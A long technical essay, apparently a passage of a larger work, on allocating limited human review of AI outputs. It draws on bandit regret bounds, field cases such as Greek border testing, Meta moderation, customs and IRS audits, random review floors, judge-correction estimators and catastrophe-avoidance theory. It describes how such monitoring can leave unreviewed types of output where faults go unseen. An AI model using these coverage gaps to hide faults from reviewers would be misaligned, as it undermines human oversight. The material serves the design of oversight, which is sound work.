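In *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks*, Flajolet and Jaillet (2015) distinguish two kinds of bound. A *distribution-free* bound holds for any fault rates and typically grows like √T. A *distribution-dependent* bound can grow as slowly as ln T, but it contains a factor such as 1/Δ, which grows without limit as the options approach a tie. They prove logarithmic bounds for four kinds of problem without contexts, including one in which each action uses a fixed amount of a resource, as a review does.

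The conditions are stricter if consumption is random. Sankararaman and Slivkins show that logarithmic regret then essentially requires a single resource besides time and a single best arm, apart from skipping. In a wide range of other cases, every algorithm has regret of order √T. If the team treated whole rules as arms, it would not meet the single-best-arm condition, because its best policy mixes two rules. But the team sees each output's type before deciding, and it knows that a review uses exactly one unit.

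That is the setting of Wu, Srikant and colleagues, in *Algorithms with Logarithmic or Sublinear Regret for Constrained Contextual Bandits*. Like Xu's, their algorithm keeps re-solving the linear program, but it needs only the order of the fault rates. If the order is known, the total regret stays below a constant, no matter how long the process runs:

(v₁ − v_J) / (1 − e^(−2g²)).

Here v₁ and v_J are the highest and lowest fault rates. The number g is the distance from the review rate to the nearest running total of the types' shares of all outputs, with the types ranked by fault rate. Type C makes up 4% of outputs, and C and B together make up 20%. The review rate is 5%, so the nearest total is 4% and g is 0.01. The constant is then about 975 catches, more than the best policy makes in eleven days.

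When the algorithm also has to learn the order, it adds an upper confidence bound for each type. Its regret then grows like ln T, except at review rates of exactly 4% or 20% (budgets of 400 and 2,000), where there is no single shadow price and the bound grows like √T. Even with known rates, the bound for exactly 400 reviews a day grows faster than the bound for 500 but stays below it for the first 39 years. For rules of this kind, *Contextual Decision-Making with Knapsacks Beyond the Worst Case* (2022) gives a general bound of order √(T log T) plus the estimation error.

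Regret can be large even when it grows slowly. Wu and colleagues' proof relies on 2 ln T/Δ² trials to rank two types with high probability. For types A and B over thirty days, that is about 20,600 reviews, which is more than the team has for that period and about a hundred times the 200 in the table.

Xu's regret bound, from August 2026, is an even stronger example. It grows like (ln T)³ and assumes that the budget is proportional to T and that the learner knows how often each type arrives. Its largest term is 252 × I × J² × (ln T)³/Δ, where I is the number of types, J is the number of actions other than skipping, and Δ is the difference in value per output between the best and second-best corner solutions of the linear program. The second-best solution gives the last 100 reviews to type A instead of B, which makes Δ 0.00035. For a single day, the bound exceeds a billion catches, although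 the day has only 184 faults. The advantage over the fixed rate would take about two million years to overtake the bound.

Xu's simulations suggest that losses in practice are much lower than the (ln T)³ result implies. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, with three customer types, five products and four resources, the loss grew roughly in line with ln T. The (ln T)³ result is useful for comparing how algorithms scale, but a team that wants to know how long it has to wait would do better to simulate its own fault rates.

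### Rare faults, many features and wrong models

If all three fault rates were ten times lower, the team would need about 2,000 reviews each of A and B to rank them as reliably, and the training period would grow from one day to more than eight. The advantage over the fixed rate would also be ten times smaller, so Agrawal and Devanur's bound would take four and a half years to fall below it, instead of 22 days. Type A would have a fault rate of 0.05%, so the team would have to review about 6,000 of its outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault.

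Learning slowly about rare faults does little harm if they are no more severe than others, since there are few to miss. It does a lot of harm when they are severe. If, as in the payment example, a fault in type A does fifty times as much harm as one in type C, type A should get the reviews when its fault rate is above 0.4%. Its true rate is 0.5%, but establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 0.4% takes around 13,500 reviews, or 27 days of the whole budget, even if the team knows type C's rate exactly.

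More features also slow learning. The regret bound is proportional to the number of features, m, so the number of outputs needed to break even grows with m². With 30 features instead of 3, and the same potential advantage, breaking even takes six years instead of 22 days.

Learning the fault rate of each combination of features separately is usually worse than using a linear model with many features. Ten task types, ten user groups and ten model versions form 1,000 combinations, and at 200 reviews for each, the team would need 400 days. With a linear model, the team has only 30 weights to learn, one for each task type, user group and model version, so what it learns about a model version in one task carries over to all the others. If most features are irrelevant, the method in *High-dimensional Linear Bandits with Knapsacks* can do better still by searching for the few that matter. Its regret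 grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

This sharing of information works only if the model is right. Suppose an AI system and its tools can each be old or new, with all four combinations equally common, and the fault rate is 10% when their versions differ and 1% when they match. A linear model with one weight for a new system and one for new tools can't represent this. Fitted to an even spread of reviews, it predicts 5.5% for every combination, because a new component raises the fault rate when the other is old and lowers it when the other is new. The learner then can't tell which outputs are riskier, and it catches about 27 faults a day, the same as the fixed rate. If it estimated a separate rate for each combination, it would soon find the mismatched pairs and catch 50 a day.

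The regret guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning that the true values fit some model in the class the learner considers. If they don't, more data won't correct the resulting error. Han and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point to experiments without knapsack constraints where, when the model was right, methods that assume one did better than methods that don't.

A learner can also search a given list for the best policy without modelling fault rates, as Badanidiyuru, Langford and Slivkins proposed. The method's guarantee holds even if no simple formula describes the faults, although the learner will do no better than the best mixture of policies on the list. However, Agrawal and Devanur prove that finding the best linear policy for a given set of records is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case once there are many features.

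## Has learned routing caught more than fixed sampling?

In the shared example, learned routing overtakes a fixed sampling rate on the first day, but the example makes learning easy. The fullest field evidence comes from Greece, where a system called Eva selected arriving travellers for COVID-19 tests from 6 August to 1 November 2020. In the peak season, its tests found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as the same number of random tests would have.

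### How Eva chose whom to test

Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe a problem much like the review team's in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. Greece could test about 5,300 travellers a day, far fewer than arrived. It could not quickly buy more capacity because the laboratory machines had a backlog of three to six months, according to Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*. Each of the 40 points of entry had its own daily budget of tests, and only about two tests in a thousand came back positive. The context came from a form that every household filled in at least 24 hours before arrival, giving country and region of origin, age and gender.

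At the start of each day, Eva assigned all the day's tests in one batch. It grouped travellers into types, which it redefined once a week. A type was normally a country, but a region became its own type if recent results showed that it was notably riskier than the rest of its country. Age and gender never improved the predictions, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

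Eva estimated the prevalence of infection in each type from only the last 14 days of results, because prevalence kept changing. With so few positives, the raw share of positive tests was so unreliable that on 1 September, guessing zero for every country would have had a smaller average error. Eva therefore moved each estimate towards the average of similar countries, and moved it further when a type had few tests. If that average is 0.2% and counts for as much as 500 tests, one positive in 50 tests gives an estimate of (1 + 1)/(500 + 50), or 0.36%, instead of 2%.

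Each type also had an index that, like an upper confidence bound, combined its estimated prevalence with the uncertainty of the estimate. Eva assigned each test to the type with the highest index. Because results took up to 48 hours, the same type would have kept the highest index and received test after test. Eva avoided this by entering the expected result of each test as soon as it assigned the test. That left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the index fell until another type had the highest one.

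When travellers of the chosen type were arriving at several ports, Eva followed a rule of thumb and picked the port with the most tests left. Bastani and colleagues say that combining budget constraints with batches and changing prevalence is an open problem, so none of the regret guarantees for bandits with knapsacks covers Eva.

Eva used about 40% of its tests for exploration, on travellers whom a system guided only by the estimates would not have tested. Most of them came from types with moderate prevalence, so the average prevalence among those tested was only about 20% lower than under such a system. The designers tuned Eva to give every type with enough arrivals at least 500 tests per fortnight, which they considered enough to tell a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. By the measure used for the shared example, 500 tests of each type would rank two such types correctly about 81% of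 the time.

### Estimating what random tests would have found

Greece ran no randomised trial comparing Eva with random testing, so Bastani and colleagues used Eva's own results to estimate what random testing would have found, using *inverse propensity weighting*. Eva chose travellers at random within each type, so the ones it tested represent that type. Suppose Eva tested half the arrivals from a country and found ten infections, and random testing would have covered a fifth of those arrivals. Random testing would then have found about 10 × 0.2/0.5 = 4 infections. Adding up these figures over all countries and days gives the estimate for random testing.

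The method needs no model of who is infected, but it works only for types that the system sometimes tests. It would fail for the best policy in the shared example, which reviews all of type C, one in sixteen of type B and none of type A. From that policy's 80 catches in C and 4 in B, the method would correctly estimate that a fixed 5% rate catches 80 × 0.05 = 4 faults in C and 4 × 0.05/0.0625 = 3.2 in B. With no type A results to reweight, it would put the fixed rate's total at 7.2 instead of 9.2. To measure the advantage of learned routing, a team has to keep reviewing some outputs of every type at a known rate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) similarly concludes that comparing strategies on real insurance data requires claims that the insurer chose for investigation at random.

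Eva explored enough to meet this condition for most travellers, but some uncertainty remains. The researchers had to estimate the number of arrivals because many people who filed a form never travelled. They also left out the cases with the most extreme weights, and they had designed the system they were evaluating.

### Why the advantage shrank in October

In August and September, random testing would have found 54.1% (±8.7 points) of the infections that Eva found, so Eva found 1.85 times as many. In October, random testing would have found 73.4% (±11.0 points), and the ratio fell to 1.36. Fewer tourists were arriving by then, and the share of travellers tested had risen from about 18% to 31%.

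The theory predicts a change in this direction. Under random checks, catches grow in proportion to the number of checks, as *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) states for fraud detection. Under the best policy, an extra check never adds more catches than the average existing check. The ratio of the best policy's catches to those from random checks can therefore only stay level or fall as the budget grows, as it does in the shared example.

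| Share checked | Eva's ratio to random | Best policy in the shared example | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | 9.1 | 20 |
| 18.4% | 1.85 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 31.0% | 1.36 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Eva's ratios are well below those of the shared example. Country of origin predicts infection less well than the three types predict faults, and Eva also had to keep exploring, whereas the best policy in the example starts with the rates. Eva probably caught a larger share of infected arrivals in October. If random testing finds infections in proportion to the share of travellers tested, Eva caught about 34% of infected arrivals in the peak season and 42% afterwards.

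Comparing the two seasons does not cleanly test the theory, because the infection rate and the mix of travellers also changed, and the two margins of error just overlap. But the ratio also varied day to day with the share of travellers tested, and it reached between two and four during the busiest travel.

### Stronger benchmarks than random

Bastani and colleagues themselves call random testing a "weak benchmark". Greece could have targeted travellers using other countries' published statistics, without learning from its own tests. In the peak season, the best such rule would have tested travellers in proportion to the share of positive tests in their home country, and would have found 79.7% of the infections that Eva found. This simple rule would therefore have closed more than half of the gap between random testing and Eva. Learning from its own tests let Eva find 1.25 times as many infections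 as the rule would have. In October, Eva found 1.09 times as many as the best public rule would have, which was based on cases per head.

The public figures described a country's general population, not the people who travelled from it, and they typically lagged the prevalence among travellers by nine days. A review team may likewise have to choose between general error statistics for a model and the results of its own reviews.

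Meta has compared a bandit with a strong alternative in live use. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a bandit that decides whether to send each social media post to a human reviewer or leave it up. Many models score every post for different kinds of risk. The bandit learns from the reviewers' verdicts how much weight to give each score, updates those weights every five minutes and gradually discounts old verdicts.

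In August 2021, Meta ran this system alongside its previous ranker for twelve days, in an A/B test with more than two million reviews. With reviewer capacity held fixed, the bandit raised the value of the reviewed posts by 13% (95% interval 0.9% to 25.2%), where value combines severity with expected views. The previous ranker was also a trained model, so the 13% is a gain over good targeting. The researchers estimate that, at Meta's scale, the previous ranker would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer-hours a year to match the bandit.

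### Customs and workplace inspections

Customs data allow a comparison without reweighting. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all imports, so the result of every choice was known. It simulates an office that cut its inspections to 10% of imports and retrained its fraud model every week on the goods it had inspected. The table gives the extra duty collected as a percentage of the most any selection could have collected, averaged over the last 13 weeks.

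| Country | All random | All targeted | 90% targeted, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 7.9 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| N | 10.0 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| T | 11.1 | 15.6 | 56.7 |

In countries M and N, targeting collected about eight times as much as random inspection. In country T, it was barely better than random. The targeted system made 410,949 inspections but checked only 1,392 importers. Trade had shifted, with new source countries for some goods, but the system kept inspecting familiar importers. Many of its choices were worse than random. Among goods that the targeted system inspected but the mixed system did not, the fraud rate was 5.9%, below the national average of 8.2%.

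The mixed system's 41,100 exploratory inspections reached 8,744 importers and gave its fraud model much better data. The goods that only its targeted part selected had a fraud rate of 36.4%. These results count against purely greedy selection more than against bandits, because a bandit algorithm would also have explored. It is harder to settle how much to explore. After 120 weeks, the best share of exploration was 1% in country M and 30% in country T, and an office could not have known that in advance.

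The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, had a programme for some of the most hazardous workplaces but too few inspectors to visit them all, so it chose among them at random. The evaluation covered about 29,000 establishments, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over the next five years. They then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have helped most. They did not test this targeting in a trial, but calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces instead. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) puts the difference at up to 16,000 injured workers over a decade.

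That factor of two is the gain over selecting from a list of workplaces already known to be dangerous, so the gain over random inspection of all workplaces would probably be larger. Johnson and colleagues also found that inspecting the workplaces where they expected the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as inspecting those where they expected inspections to prevent the most. If review works similarly, a team can rank outputs by expected faults without modeling how much harm each review prevents.

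### Financial answers from language models

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested targeted review on AI outputs. Three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 numerical questions about company filings and got 30% to 40% of them wrong. Wang ranked the answers by how suspicious they looked and counted the errors in the top 20%, as if reviewers had time for only those.

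Some rankings used *output-level signals*, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words or its judgement of whether its answer was true. Others used *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. Wang separately examined *confidently wrong* answers, meaning wrong answers that the model repeated in all eight further attempts.

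| Model | All errors: output-level signals | All errors: probes | Confidently wrong: output-level signals | Confidently wrong: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37–38% | 38–45% | 23–25% | 38–40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36–38% | 33–38% | 7–11% | 26–30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32–38% | 39–44% | 22% | 33–34% |

Reviewing a random fifth of the answers would catch, on average, 20% of each kind of error. All the rankings caught more than that across all errors. But for confidently wrong answers, output-level signals were only slightly better than random review on two models and much worse on Llama. These signals send visibly doubtful answers to reviewers first, so confident errors end up far down the list. The probes caught 26–40% of confident errors with the same number of reviews, so the benefit of routing depended on the quality of the context.

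Whether Llama's output-level signals are worse than random review overall depends on how harmful its confident errors are. Only about one in eight of its errors was a confident one. Ranking answers by the model's own judgement of them catches fewer of these errors than random review does, but about twice as many of the others. Confident errors would have to do roughly ten times as much harm as other errors for random review to be better.

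The study tests a score that doesn't improve through reviews. Wang trained the probes in advance on questions with known answers, so the results leave out the losses a learner would incur while exploring. Ranking by score alone also ignores how uncertain the score is. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) criticises the fixed thresholds that platforms use for the same weakness. The probes also need access to a model's activations, which companies that use a model through someone else's interface don't have. Probes trained on one set of financial questions did markedly worse on another, where they usually fell below the output-level signals.

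### What carries over to AI outputs

None of these studies tested a budgeted bandit on AI outputs in the field. Wang's study covers AI outputs but doesn't involve learning from reviews. Eva and Meta's system both learned in live use, but Eva learned from travellers and Meta's system from users' posts.

Eva's results are encouraging for finding rare faults. Only two in every thousand tests were positive, so Eva had about eleven positives a day to learn from, spread over some 170 countries of origin. The invented team would find about 29 faults on its training day, in only three types. Eva also beat random testing despite late results and separate budgets, both of which many review teams have.

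The size of the gain is harder to transfer, partly because it depends on how common faults are. Qwen3 got 30% of its answers wrong, so even perfect routing could have caught at most 3.3 times as many errors as random review, and that limit rises as faults become rarer. Reviewers who followed the best probe had to check 2.7% of Qwen3's correct answers to catch 27% of its errors, and 9.2% to catch 45%. If a probe separated faulty from sound outputs equally well in the shared example, where only 1.84% are faulty, the team would have to review 3.1% of all outputs to catch 27% of the faults and 9.9% to catch 45%. At a 5% review rate, it would catch about 32% of the faults, or 59 a day, which is more than six times the fixed rate's 9.2 but fewer than the best policy's 84.

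Eva's categories may also have been more stable than a review team's. The countries of origin stayed the same all summer even as prevalence changed, so two weeks of tests usually gave a usable estimate. Two weeks of reviews are less useful to a team if its AI system changes version before it can use the results. Every traveller's test cost about the same, but one output may take a reviewer a minute and another an afternoon, so a team could not simply copy Eva's ranking.

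## What does a policy that maximises catches leave out?

In the shared example, the best policy catches 84 of the 184 daily faults and lets 100 through. A real team would see only the 84. Suppose type A's fault rate were 2% instead of 0.5%. The best policy would still skip type A, because reviewing type B would still be worth more. It would still catch 84 faults a day but let 220 through. The team's records would look the same in both cases, so the team couldn't tell from its catches how many faults remain. Maximising catches also combines all harms into one total, in which enough small catches can outweigh a single irreversible failure.

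### Why the review record is biased

*Selective labels* are outcomes that can be seen only for the cases someone selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions to illustrate the problem. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court, which is what courts want risk scores to predict. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, *verification bias*. A test's measured accuracy can be wrong if doctors choose only some patients to get the definitive diagnosis.

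The invented team finds 84 faults in 500 reviews, a rate of 16.8%. That is about nine times the true rate of 1.84%, because the team reviews the outputs it expects to be faulty. Reviewing more outputs chosen the same way would not remove the bias.

The usual remedy is the kind of reweighting that Bastani and colleagues used. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the standard corrections require that every case has some chance of selection and that the recorded features account for whatever links selection to the outcome. In the formal model of *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), selection can also depend on unrecorded features, which breaks the second condition. A reviewer who picks outputs because they look odd creates this problem. A routing program that uses only recorded features avoids it,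 but the best policy still has its gap in type A.

Learning adds another bias, even for types the team reviews. Suppose 4% of type B outputs are faulty. The team reviews 25 of them and gives up on the type if they are all clean. Otherwise it reviews another 75. The first 25 are all clean 36% of the time, and the team then records a fault rate of zero and never corrects it. On average, the recorded rate is 2.9%. A learner that stops reviewing types when it finds few faults early on will underestimate their fault rates in the same way.

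### One set of tax audits for two purposes

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses separate audits to estimate unpaid tax and to recover it. Each year it audits about 15,000 tax returns, drawn at random within groups of taxpayers, to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. It chooses the recovery audits by risk score and leaves their results out of the estimate.

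Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both maximise reward and estimate a population average. They treated the returns audited at random from 2006 to 2014 as a small population, so the result of auditing any return was already known. In each simulated year, a selection method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 items of information about each. Its reward was the tax adjustment each audit had produced. Results arrived a year late, so every method chose at random for the first two years. After each year's results, the method also had to estimate the average adjustment over the whole population. The researchers repeated the simulation with 20 subsamples of the data.

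Most of the methods used a random forest, a prediction model that averages many decision trees. The greedy method audited the returns with the highest predicted adjustments, an optimistic method added a bonus for uncertainty, and the ε-greedy method made a small share of its choices at random. All three estimated the population average from the model's predictions.

The researchers' own method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, replaces the fixed ranking with a lottery that favours risky returns:

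1. The model predicts the adjustment for every return.
2. A formula converts each prediction into a score without changing the order. A parameter α sets how sharply the scores rise with predicted risk.
3. The method groups returns with similar scores into bins.
4. For each audit, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, and then draws a return from that bin with equal chances.

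With α near zero, the draw is almost uniform. A large α sends most audits to the riskiest bin. Either way, the method knows the probability p with which it selected each return, so it can reweight the results in the same way as Bastani and colleagues. It uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which, ignoring the survey weights, is

estimate = (1/N) Σ r/p,

where N is the number of returns in the population, r is an audit's result and the sum covers the audited returns. The estimate is unbiased even if the model's predictions are poor. Its weakness is variance, because a single surprising result with a small p can move it a long way. To limit this, the researchers can set a minimum probability for every bin.

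| Selection method | Adjustments found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from its random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
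| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for reward | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for lower variance | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Every targeted method found more than three times as much as random selection, and the confidence intervals for the targeted methods' totals overlap. Adaptive Bin Sampling therefore removed nearly all the bias with little or no loss of reward. (The random methods' estimates are unbiased in theory, so their small biases are due to chance.) The greedy method found the most, partly because tax returns vary so much that it explored by accident. It did not collapse as the greedy customs system in country T did, but its estimate of the average was off by 16%.

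Whether the unbiased estimate is better depends on how it is used. Combining bias and variance, the typical error is about 25% for the lower-variance version of Adaptive Bin Sampling and 10% for ε-greedy with the model's estimate. The model can use data from earlier years, while Adaptive Bin Sampling starts each estimate afresh. Averaging over more years reduces random error but not bias. If the table's figures describe single years, and if the biases stay constant and the random errors are independent, then the average from Adaptive Bin Sampling becomes more accurate than the greedy method's after about two years and ε-greedy's after about fifteen.

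An agency also can't tell how large a model's bias is without some random audits for comparison. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many public uses if they have no guarantee against bias.

### What a random floor costs

The simplest way for a review team to give every output a chance of review is a *random floor*, a share of the review budget reserved for randomly drawn outputs, whatever the learned policy recommends. Suppose the invented team reserves 50 of its 500 reviews. On an average day, these go to 40 outputs of type A, 8 of type B and 2 of type C. The other 450 reviews cover the rest of type C and 52 more outputs of type B. Compared with having no floor, 40 reviews move from B to A, and each move loses 0.035 catches. The floor therefore reduces catches by 1.4 a day, to 82.6.

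After 30 days, the team has 1,500 random reviews, which give the overall fault rate of 1.84% to within about 0.7 percentage points (with 95% confidence). By also using its targeted reviews, the team can halve this margin to about 0.35 points, or 35 faults a day, without doing more reviews. It reviews every output of type C, so it knows that type's exact fault count. It reviews one in 27 outputs of type B and one in 200 of type A, so it counts each fault found in B as 27 and each one in A as 200. If type A had a 2% fault rate, the team would notice, because it would find about 24 type A faults a month in its random reviews instead of 6.

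A floor of 10 reviews a day would reduce catches by only 0.3 but double the margin to 0.7 points. A floor of 100 would reduce catches by 2.8 and narrow the margin only slightly, to 0.34 points, because the extra reviews of type A would leave too few for type B. The best size depends on how the faults are distributed, but in this example raising the floor stops being useful at about a tenth of the budget.

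The floor would also make it riskier to hide faults in a type of output that the policy would otherwise skip. It can vary between outputs, as long as the team records each output's probability of review before drawing the sample.

### Can an AI judge replace the random reviews?

Many teams already have an AI judge that scores every output, including those that no person reads. This removes the gap in coverage, but the judge's scores contain errors. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Best arm identification with LLM judges and limited human audits*) studies a manager who wants to find the best of several set-ups, such as different models or prompts. A judge scores every output, and the manager can pay for a human check of any of them.

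The judge's scores alone provably can't show which set-up is better if the judge's bias may differ between set-ups. A judge might give longer answers higher scores, for example, which would favour whichever set-up writes more. For any method that never asks a human, there are two possible situations that produce identical scores, with a different set-up being better in each. In at least one of them, the method picks the wrong set-up at least half the time, however many scores it collects.

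Checking only the outputs with suspicious scores doesn't solve the problem either. If π(F) is the probability that an output with score F gets a human check, and Y is the human verdict, the plain average of the verdicts approaches

E[π(F)Y] / E[π(F)]

instead of the true average E[Y]. Their solution is to use the judge's average score and correct it with the human checks:

estimate = average of F + (A/π)(Y − F),

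where A is 1 if a human checked the output and 0 otherwise. This is the Horvitz–Thompson idea applied to the judge's errors. It again requires a minimum probability of a check for every output. A good judge makes the gaps Y − F small, which makes the estimate more precise. A bad judge makes it less precise but doesn't bias it.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with humans checking 5%, 10% and 15% of the cases. It also degraded the simulated judges so that they all scored too high, made strongly correlated errors, or all failed on the same 8% of cases. The confidence statements remained valid each time because they rely on the checks being chosen at random. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how many human ratings a team needs, based on how well the judge's ratings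 predict them. It contrasts this with the common practice of testing a judge against people once and then relying on the judge alone.

A team can need far fewer human labels when it only wants to choose between systems. In one experiment by Ao and colleagues, four combinations of model and prompt classified 385 questions from bank customers. Uniform sampling needed 222 human labels on average to find a combination whose accuracy was within a percentage point of the best. Sampling only the 47 questions on which the four disagreed needed 28, and an adaptive version needed 24. The other 338 questions could not affect the comparison, because all four gave the same answer. But labels on the 47 questions would not show how often all four were wrong together, so a team that wants to know how many faults remain can't save labels this way.

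The general method can also be slow. In another experiment with four set-ups, the version with the fewest assumptions had not reached a decision after 2,000 rounds in any of 1,000 runs.

### When the estimate is the goal

If a team mainly wants an accurate estimate, the best allocation lies between the fixed rate and the policy that maximises catches. The square-root rule that Ye and colleagues use goes back to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. With n checks on a task, the variance of its estimate is A/n, where A is again the variation that the AI's predictions leave unexplained, so one more check reduces the variance by about A/n². The rule allocates checks so that this reduction, multiplied by the task's importance and divided by the cost of a check, is equal across tasks.

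The table compares this rule with the other options for the invented team. The margins are for the overall fault rate after 30 days and use all the reviews, weighted by type.

| Allocation | Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Reviews of C | Catches a day | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% rate | 400 | 80 | 20 | 9.2 | ±0.20 points |
| Neyman's rule | 272 | 151 | 77 | 23 | ±0.16 points |
| Best policy with 50 random reviews | 40 | 60 | 400 | 82.6 | ±0.35 points |
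| Best policy | 0 | 100 | 400 | 84 | no estimate for type A |

Neyman's rule gives a more precise estimate than the fixed rate and catches more than twice as many faults. Once a team has a rough idea of the fault rates, the fixed rate is therefore not the best choice even for measurement, though it is still safer for a team that knows nothing about its types.

In practice, the team has to learn A while it collects the checks. The policy of Ye and colleagues, TRD-UCB (for Tuned Rectification-Difficulty with an upper confidence bound), does this in a loop. It first buys a few human labels for every task. From these it estimates how much weight the AI's predictions deserve, between 0 and 1, and how much variation is left after using them. It then adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate of A and sends the next label to the task with the highest value of

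w(A + margin) / (cn²),

where w is the task's importance and c the cost of a label. As a task collects labels, n² grows and the policy moves on to others. The excess error compared with an *oracle* that knows every A shrinks at the rate ln B/B². The oracle's own error shrinks only at the rate 1/B, so the relative loss from having to learn disappears as the budget grows.

In simulations with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, TRD-UCB's objective (the weighted sum of variances) was 3.4% above the oracle's, compared with 36.4% for uniform allocation. The benefit was much smaller on real data from 68 survey questions, answered by people and by an AI model that imitated them. There, TRD-UCB needed at most 4.5% fewer labels to reach the same actual error as uniform allocation, and uniform allocation was more accurate below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question.

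The gain was small partly because the ideal number of labels for a question grows only with the square root of its unexplained variance. The hardest question had ten times as much unexplained variance as the easiest, so it needed only about three times as many labels. In constructed versions of the data where the questions were closer in difficulty, uniform allocation had the lowest actual error of all the policies that didn't know A in advance.

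The poor results with small budgets came mainly from yes-or-no questions. If the first few answers to such a question agree by chance, the policy underestimates the variance and stops asking too early. Rare faults make this more likely. There is a 78% chance that the first 50 reviews of type A find no fault, which makes the estimated variance zero. The policy then keeps sending reviews there only because of the margin for uncertainty, so a team with rare faults needs a generous margin or a random floor.

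Sometimes a team wants its checks to improve later decisions, such as which model should handle which task. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, design a bandit for this. It acts, receives a proxy signal such as a judge's score, and only then decides whether to obtain the true outcome. The probability of a check depends on how much the outcome would help to separate the competing policies, multiplied by how uncertain it still is after the proxy signal. A check is of little use if all the policies would have made the same choice. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound is proportional to 1 + √(T/B). At a 5% review rate (B/T = 0.05), this factor is about 5.5, less than three times its value of 2 when humans check everything.

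### One failure that nobody can undo

A random floor measures common faults well, but it offers little protection against a very rare disaster. Suppose each type A output also has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's data. With 8,000 type A outputs a day, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 25%.

The policy that maximises value can include this risk only as a severity weight. A type A review is worth as much as a type B review if the team counts one disaster as 350,000 ordinary faults. With any smaller weight, the policy skips type A, which leaves the risk in place but catches 3.5 more ordinary faults a day. A larger weight would reduce the risk only slightly, because even all 500 reviews would cover just a sixteenth of type A outputs and lower the yearly risk from 25% to 24%.

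The team would do better to find out which outputs can cause the damage. Suppose the whole risk comes from 50 outputs a day that have permission to delete data. The team could review all 50 first and apply the shadow price to the rest. If reviewers never miss the danger, this removes the risk and reduces ordinary catches by 1.75 a day. With the random floor as well, the team would still make about 81 of the 84 catches.

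This rule requires the team to recognise the dangerous outputs in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the case where it can't. In the paper's model, an agent receives a series of inputs. For each one, it either acts on its own or asks a *mentor*, who shows it what to do. In the review problem, the agent is the AI system and the mentor is a reviewer who checks an output before release. Each action has a payoff μ, the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

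The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of getting through all T rounds safely. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. When the risks are small, a product is close to one minus the sum of the risks, so the main difference from an ordinary bandit is how small the regret must be. Regret of order √T is good for missed catches but useless when the lost value is the probability of catastrophe, because the total grows with T. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to tend to zero and also want the agent to ask about an ever smaller share of inputs.

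### Why asking rarely can be fatal

In general, an agent can't both ask for help rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of inputs on which the agent asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the mentor would be certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent would be almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. There are far more sections than questions the agent can ask, so it has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake carries a tiny risk, but there are even more rounds than sections, so the risks add up.

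For example, take a million rounds, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions. With the steepest payoffs in the proof, a wrong action has an average 1-in-120,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent makes about 480,000 wrong choices, so its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is about 2%.

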